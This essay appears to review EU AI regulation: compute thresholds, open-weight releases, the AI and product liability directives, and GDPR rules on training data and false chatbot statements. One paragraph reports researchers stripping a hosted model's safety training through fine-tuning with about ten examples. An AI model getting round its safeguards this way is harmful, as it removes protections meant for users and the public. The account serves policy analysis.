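His December proposal was strict enough to rule out the open release of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, a model that hobbyists could run on a good home computer. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which by the same calculation took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations.

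A model above the Act's threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can classify a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model or change the threshold without a new law. Lobbyists have asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers less capable models than legislators intended. *Taxonomy to Regulation* gives a reason to lower it instead, because Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, outperformed ChatGPT-3.5 but fell below the threshold.

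Both complaints have some basis. The largest developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more of their models each year. Meanwhile, others learn to achieve the same ability with less computation, so a model that once needed 10^25 operations may later need far fewer. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have covered more of these efficient models for a while, but later ones would have fallen below that too.

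### A biology model below the line

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine a protein-design model that at first seems to support Hacker's lower threshold. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can speed up work on vaccines, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

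The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological models are unlikely to add much danger in practice. Still, anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and the Act barely regulates it.

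The main obstacle is the definition of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it would not normally count. Since only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, lowering the threshold for systemic risk would not bring ESM3 under the Act.

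The open version of ESM3 would not reach Hacker's threshold either. Qureshi and colleagues state that its training took 1.07 × 10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens, but a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through those tokens. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through hosted access with safety filters. A threshold of 10^24 would therefore exclude the version that anybody can copy while covering the one that the developer already controls. ESM3 is good evidence that the Act overlooks some risky models, but it is also evidence against using training computation to identify them.

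### Systemic risk without a threshold

Hacker has since come to a similar conclusion. He and his colleagues argue in their paper on systemic risk that a computation threshold can miss a small system that critical infrastructure depends on and catch a large model that hardly anyone relies on. They also criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to the abilities of the "most advanced" models. If half of Europe's large employers used the same biased hiring tool, a rejected applicant would face the same bias at company after company, even if the model was old or simple.

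They propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, whether the harm to society exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm is irreversible, and whether failures can spread in ways that are hard to predict. They look for such risks at four levels. Many organisations may depend on one model, or several models may fail in the same way. A company may also build a model into a platform, as with Grok, or an authority may build one into its decisions, as with predictive policing. An earlier draft from September 2025 tested the framework on terrorism, cyberattacks, discrimination, false output and environmental effects.

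These criteria describe the hiring case much better than a count of operations does, but they are harder to apply. A developer can calculate the computation before training starts, whereas nobody can tell how many employers will depend on a model until they have bought it. One possible compromise is to count users, as the DSA does to decide which platforms have the strictest duties. That would work for widespread bias but not for a bioweapon, because a single user is enough to cause the harm.

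### The case for open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, disputes that restricting access makes people safer. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. In many other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data abroad. If Western governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers that are harder to supervise. He would rather build controls into the chips that run the models.

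His evidence for this shift is mostly indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that a ban on open release would leave more dangerous models in circulation than there are now.

Gomes is more convincing on the limits of hosted access. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by training it further on their own data. Researchers used this access to remove the model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A hosted model therefore needs controls on fine-tuning as well. But OpenAI could at least inspect the training data and close the account. A developer can do neither once someone has downloaded a model.

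The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so training on ten examples falls far below the limit. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that considers both computation and whether the change adds or increases risk. They also propose that the original developer and the company that modifies the model share the work of testing and compliance.

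Europe would have trouble enforcing a ban on open release in any case. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. The Act's duties for systemic-risk models apply to open models too, yet CEPS points out that a file can spread through copies that no provider controls. It suggests imposing duties on the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This would make dangerous models harder to find, though determined users could still share them elsewhere. By CEPS's figures, the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3 percent on a popular ranking, so Europe would have little time to act.

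Regulated access of the kind Hacker wanted now exists, but a private company runs it. In 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and first gave it to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to lobby for weeks to get access. Hacker wanted to copy the DSA's right of access for independent researchers, but the Act contains no such right. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but this helps only if the Commission decides to investigate.

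## Data protection and liability, 2022 to 2026

The abstract of Hacker's chapter mentions neither the GDPR nor liability. He had already written a long paper on liability, and he returned to data protection in 2026. Both fields matter for judging the AI Act, because anyone who wants compensation for harm has to rely on other laws.

### The two proposals of 2022

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. Unlike a regulation, a directive normally binds people and companies only after each member state has written it into national law.

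The first proposal, a new Product Liability Directive, would extend the 1985 rules on liability without fault to all software, including AI. Claimants would still have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage.

The second, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims under national law, which usually depend on fault. It kept each country's definition of fault but made fault easier to prove. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also presume that the breach had led to the AI system's output. The company could try to rebut both presumptions.

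Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, tests the proposals on an invented case. A face recognition system mistakes a Ms Smith for a bank robber, after its developer trained it on too few images of one gender. To prove the defect in the usual way, she would have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. Under the proposed product rules, she could argue that this was excessively difficult. She would then only have to show that the system contributed to her damage and that a defect was likely. She could also argue that the system obviously malfunctioned, since it picked the wrong person.

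A rejected job applicant would have a much harder time. If the hiring software gives her 61 points out of 100, nobody knows her "true" score, so she cannot easily show that 61 is wrong. The product rules would not cover her missed salary anyway, because they were limited to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Hacker pointed out that most high-risk uses in business, such as hiring and credit scoring, cause this kind of financial loss.

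### Hacker's alternative

Hacker called the package "half-hearted". He thought the Commission had drawn a false distinction between product liability, which does not require fault, and national liability rules that do. If one toaster in a thousand leaves the factory with a loose wire, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. But most disputes about AI concern the design, which is the same in every copy. To prove a design defect, the claimant has to show that the developer should have chosen a safer design, which is very close to proving fault. Hacker therefore wanted a single regulation with the same rules of evidence for both kinds of claim.

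He also objected to reusing the AI Act's high-risk list. A system that seriously harms five people in a society of a million may pose too little overall risk to be listed, but those five need compensation as much as any other victim.

Hacker's alternative depends on whether a system would still cause harm if it worked perfectly. A perfect tumour-detection program would harm nobody, so he would make its developer and professional users pay for any damage it causes, even without a defect. A perfect hiring tool would still reject 95 of 100 applicants for five jobs. Making its provider compensate all 95 would be absurd, so the court would presume a defect and let the provider show that the tool had worked properly and treated the applicant fairly.

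Small companies would face only the presumption for the first three years after launching a product. Hacker also suggested caps on damages and subsidised insurance to keep strict liability affordable. Strict liability would apply to foundation models only in high-risk uses. The model's developer and the company using it would both be liable to the victim and could divide the damages between themselves.

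This division of cases is sensible, and it answers the usual complaint that strict liability punishes companies for correct decisions. It gives less protection to people harmed by general chatbots. A chatbot should never falsely accuse someone of a crime, but chatting is not a high-risk use, so the victim would get only the presumption.

### The 2024 study for Parliament

Hacker (2023) reported in a blog summary, also titled *The European AI Liability Directives*, that the Council had moved ahead with the product rules while the AI Liability Directive stalled. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee later asked him to assess whether the EU still needed the AI Liability Directive. In his study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, published on 19 September 2024, he criticised the Commission for examining too few options and for cutting short its analysis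 of the costs and benefits of strict liability.

He concluded that the EU did need the directive, but in a very different form. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, his main recommendations were:

- to turn the directive into a regulation covering all software
- to extend the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, self-driving cars, more kinds of insurance and banned systems
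- to let claimants demand evidence once they had shown harm and the involvement of an AI system, unless they were competitors of the company
- to presume that missing human oversight had caused the harmful output
- to share liability along the supply chain, for example in equal parts, and to stop large suppliers from excluding it by contract

Hacker was more cautious about strict liability in the study than in his own earlier paper, and recommended only further assessment. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* criticises the study for listing the advantages and dangers of strict liability without saying how to balance them. Hacker had proposed a way to do so in the earlier paper, so his caution was probably partly political.

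Hacker faced political opposition. The Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive on 10 October 2024, three weeks after his study came out, and many governments saw little need for a second liability law. In November, France, Italy and Denmark repeated their objections to the AI Liability Directive, according to press reports cited by MediaLaws. Parliament's Internal Market Committee considered the AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

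### The withdrawal and the new product rules

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing the lack of a "foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach. It decided on the withdrawal at a meeting on 16 July and published the notice in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

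The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Cristina Frattone, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thinks American pressure may have played a part but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that industry representatives welcomed the decision, while critics called it a "strategic mistake". Frattone expects victims to lose more than companies, because the proposal would have helped claimants get evidence, but companies would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's liability law.

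Eight days after the Commission's July meeting, Parliament published another study it had commissioned, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*. In it, Bertolini (2025) calls for strict liability for high-risk systems, with one operator responsible to the victim. According to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, he also found that the new product rules still depend on fault in substance and do not adequately compensate victims of AI. Hacker made the same objection in 2022.

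Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers products that come onto the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. The directive keeps the easier rules of evidence that would have helped Ms Smith, but it also keeps the limits on compensable damage that Hacker criticised, so the rejected applicant still cannot claim under it.

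Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Hacker had suggested an EU fund for people harmed by such defects, so that neither they nor the manufacturer would bear the whole loss, but the directive does not create one.

### Training on data from the web

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the web, much of it about real people. Article 6 of the GDPR requires them to have a legal ground for this. They cannot ask hundreds of millions of people for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". To use this ground, a developer must have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim.

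Hacker thinks developers can often pass this test if the model is socially useful and they protect the data well (*AI in EU Law*, chapter dated 6 March 2026). The main point against them is that few people expected their old posts to end up in a language model.

Article 9 is the bigger obstacle. It protects sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, and contains no general balancing test, so a developer needs one of a fixed list of exceptions. Explicit consent is impractical for web data, and the research exception mostly excludes commercial products. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but not what others write about them.

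In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read Article 9 broadly, so data can be sensitive even if it only allows someone to infer a protected fact. If a man's neighbour posts that she drives him to a dialysis clinic every Tuesday, she reveals that he has kidney disease without naming it. A developer that collects billions of web pages cannot avoid such posts. According to Hacker, even the possibility of such an inference may be enough for Article 9 to apply.

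In 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne nevertheless ruled for Meta in summary proceedings over its AI training. The judges found that Meta's interest prevailed under Article 6. They argued on Article 9 that EU legislators knew developers needed data from the web and that some of it would be sensitive. The judges reasoned that since the legislators wanted Europe to lead in AI but had not included special permission for such training in the AI Act, they must have assumed it was already lawful.

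Hacker calls this judgment "spectacularly misguided" and the court's reading of the AI Act arbitrary. He offers little detailed argument in the chapter, but the Act supports him. It leaves the GDPR in force and expressly permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. Since legislators spelled out a permission for that narrow purpose, they are unlikely to have intended a much broader one without stating it.

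But Hacker also believes that developers can hardly train commercially useful models in the EU without a new exception. He therefore wants legislators to adopt much the same result as the court, with conditions attached.

### The GDPR omnibus

The Commission proposed such an exception in November 2025, separately from the omnibus that amended the AI Act. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow the use of sensitive data "in the context of" developing AI. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and to remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers.

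Hacker supports the exception but finds this wording too broad. He would replace "in the context of" with "necessary for" and limit the exception to training and modifying models. Otherwise a hospital might be allowed to analyse patient records because its software contained AI, while a hospital using ordinary software for the same analysis would need a different exception. He also wants state-of-the-art methods for finding and deleting sensitive data, and a list of high-impact sectors where the exception would apply.

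Limiting the exception to certain sectors is the weakest part of Hacker's plan. The limit works for a model that reads X-rays, but developers train a general language model once, for use in all sectors. If the exception covered such a model because some doctors use it, the limit would restrict little, but otherwise the largest models would still have the problem Hacker wants to solve.

Hacker also wants the exception to cover the finished model. Researchers have used suitable prompts to extract personal data from models. He compares such a model to an encrypted file, with the prompts as the key, and concludes that many models are probably personal data themselves. If the exception covered only training, a developer might be allowed to train a model but not to keep it. Courts disagree about the parallel question in copyright. In late 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model did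 not contain copies of its training pictures, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

The member states agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, companies could train AI models on personal data if they had a legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue can begin only after that. Hacker had written that adoption was possible in summer 2026.

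The privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, had attacked a leaked draft of the Council's position in *KI*, a statement of 21 September. In it, Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The organisation argues that companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case, and that the rule would affect even people who never used an AI service. The right to object in the October text partly addresses this, but people can use it only if they know that a company has their data.

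### A false accusation of murder

In a case that the privacy group noyb took up in 2025, ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a child murderer. Suppose the same thing happens to a man in Germany, and he loses his job because his employer believes the claim.

The GDPR gives the man falsely accused of child murder the most protection. It requires personal data to be accurate, and a false statement about a named person can breach this rule. Hacker would ignore trivial mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth in a casual text, but not the same mistake in an application for an identity card. He considers a false accusation of child murder serious enough to breach the rule in any context. The man can demand correction or deletion, complain to a data protection authority and claim compensation.

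Getting the correction is harder. A company can change one entry in a database, but the developer of a language model cannot easily remove one false association from billions of parameters. At best, the developer can block answers about the man, and not reliably. Hacker would consider deleting the whole model only as a last resort. The parties may also dispute who has to act, because the developer, the company offering the chatbot and even the user may share responsibility. According to noyb, the German government wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies, which would weaken the man's best claim.

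The new Product Liability Directive treats a chatbot as a product, but if the chatbot falsely accuses someone, the directive does not cover harm to their reputation or lost salary. If the accusation made them ill, they could claim for a recognised psychological injury, provided the product came onto the market after 9 December 2026. They would also have to find the right defendant. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company which substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer. They describe a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor because the new training data contained several reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. If the original developer keeps an unmodified copy, both sides can test whether the accusation came from the original model or from the fine-tuning.

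Under the AI Act, he can complain to a market surveillance authority but cannot claim compensation. The Act's right to an explanation covers certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and a chatbot's answer to a curious employer is not normally such a decision.

That leaves national law. In its *Autocomplete* ruling of 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for search suggestions that violated a person's rights if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Once Google knew of a harmful suggestion, it had to stop it from appearing again. Hacker thinks the same must apply to developers of far more powerful language models. That rule would help the man stop further accusations, but he lost his job before he first complained, and he might struggle to prove that the company had already been careless by then.

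The AI Liability Directive could have helped the man somewhat. It would have let a court presume that a proven breach of duty led to the false answer. But the Commission's version required companies to disclose evidence only about high-risk systems, so he would still have had to prove the breach without seeing OpenAI's records. Hacker's 2024 version also covered general-purpose AI and would have given him access to those records.

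### Strict liability on the model of medicines

Hacker proposed another solution in March 2026, based on section 84 of the German Medicines Act. Under that section, a manufacturer has to pay, even if it did nothing wrong, when a medicine used as intended causes more harm than medical science considers acceptable. Under his proposal, chatbot developers or deployers would be strictly liable if a model made more false statements than scientists considered acceptable and one of those statements caused serious harm.

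His justification does not fit this rule. He argues that society allows useful but risky products onto the market, and that in return manufacturers pay for harm within the accepted risk. Yet under his rule they would pay only when the risk exceeds the accepted level.

Suppose scientists set the acceptable limit at one false accusation of a serious crime per million answers about named people. A chatbot that makes one per two million and gives 100 million such answers a year would falsely accuse about 50 people. Hacker's justification implies that all 50 should receive compensation, including the man who lost his job if he is one of them. His rule would give them nothing, because the chatbot stays below the limit.

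He might even lose rights. Hacker writes that the GDPR's provisions on correction, deletion, restriction and compensation would need amending to include the new condition. Read literally, this means the man could no longer demand a correction as long as the model's error rate was acceptable.

Hacker may want an acceptable error rate to serve two purposes. Since 2022 he has wanted safe harbours with numerical limits. An acceptable error rate would give developers such a safe harbour, but it would disadvantage people harmed by systems whose error rates stay below the limit.

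The comparison with medicines has other limits. Section 84 covers death and injury to health, so it would need extending to cover damage to reputation. A patient also takes a medicine hoping to benefit, while the man may never have used the chatbot. And a medicine has a defined use and dose, whereas a chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask.

The error rates Hacker cites show how difficult it would be to set a limit. They are up to 60 to 80 percent for general models and 17 to 33 percent for specialised legal tools. These rates come from tests on legal questions, using models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot invents crimes. An authority would have to test each important model again after major updates, and separately for different kinds of question.

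Under a rule closer to Hacker's own justification, the developer would pay for every serious false accusation, and the error rate would determine only whether the model may stay on the market. Developers could insure against these payments, as manufacturers of medicines do. But they might also make chatbots refuse all questions about named people, including questions about politicians and convicted criminals that the chatbots could have answered accurately. A cap on damages, which Hacker suggested in 2022, would reduce that incentive without leaving the man to bear the whole loss.
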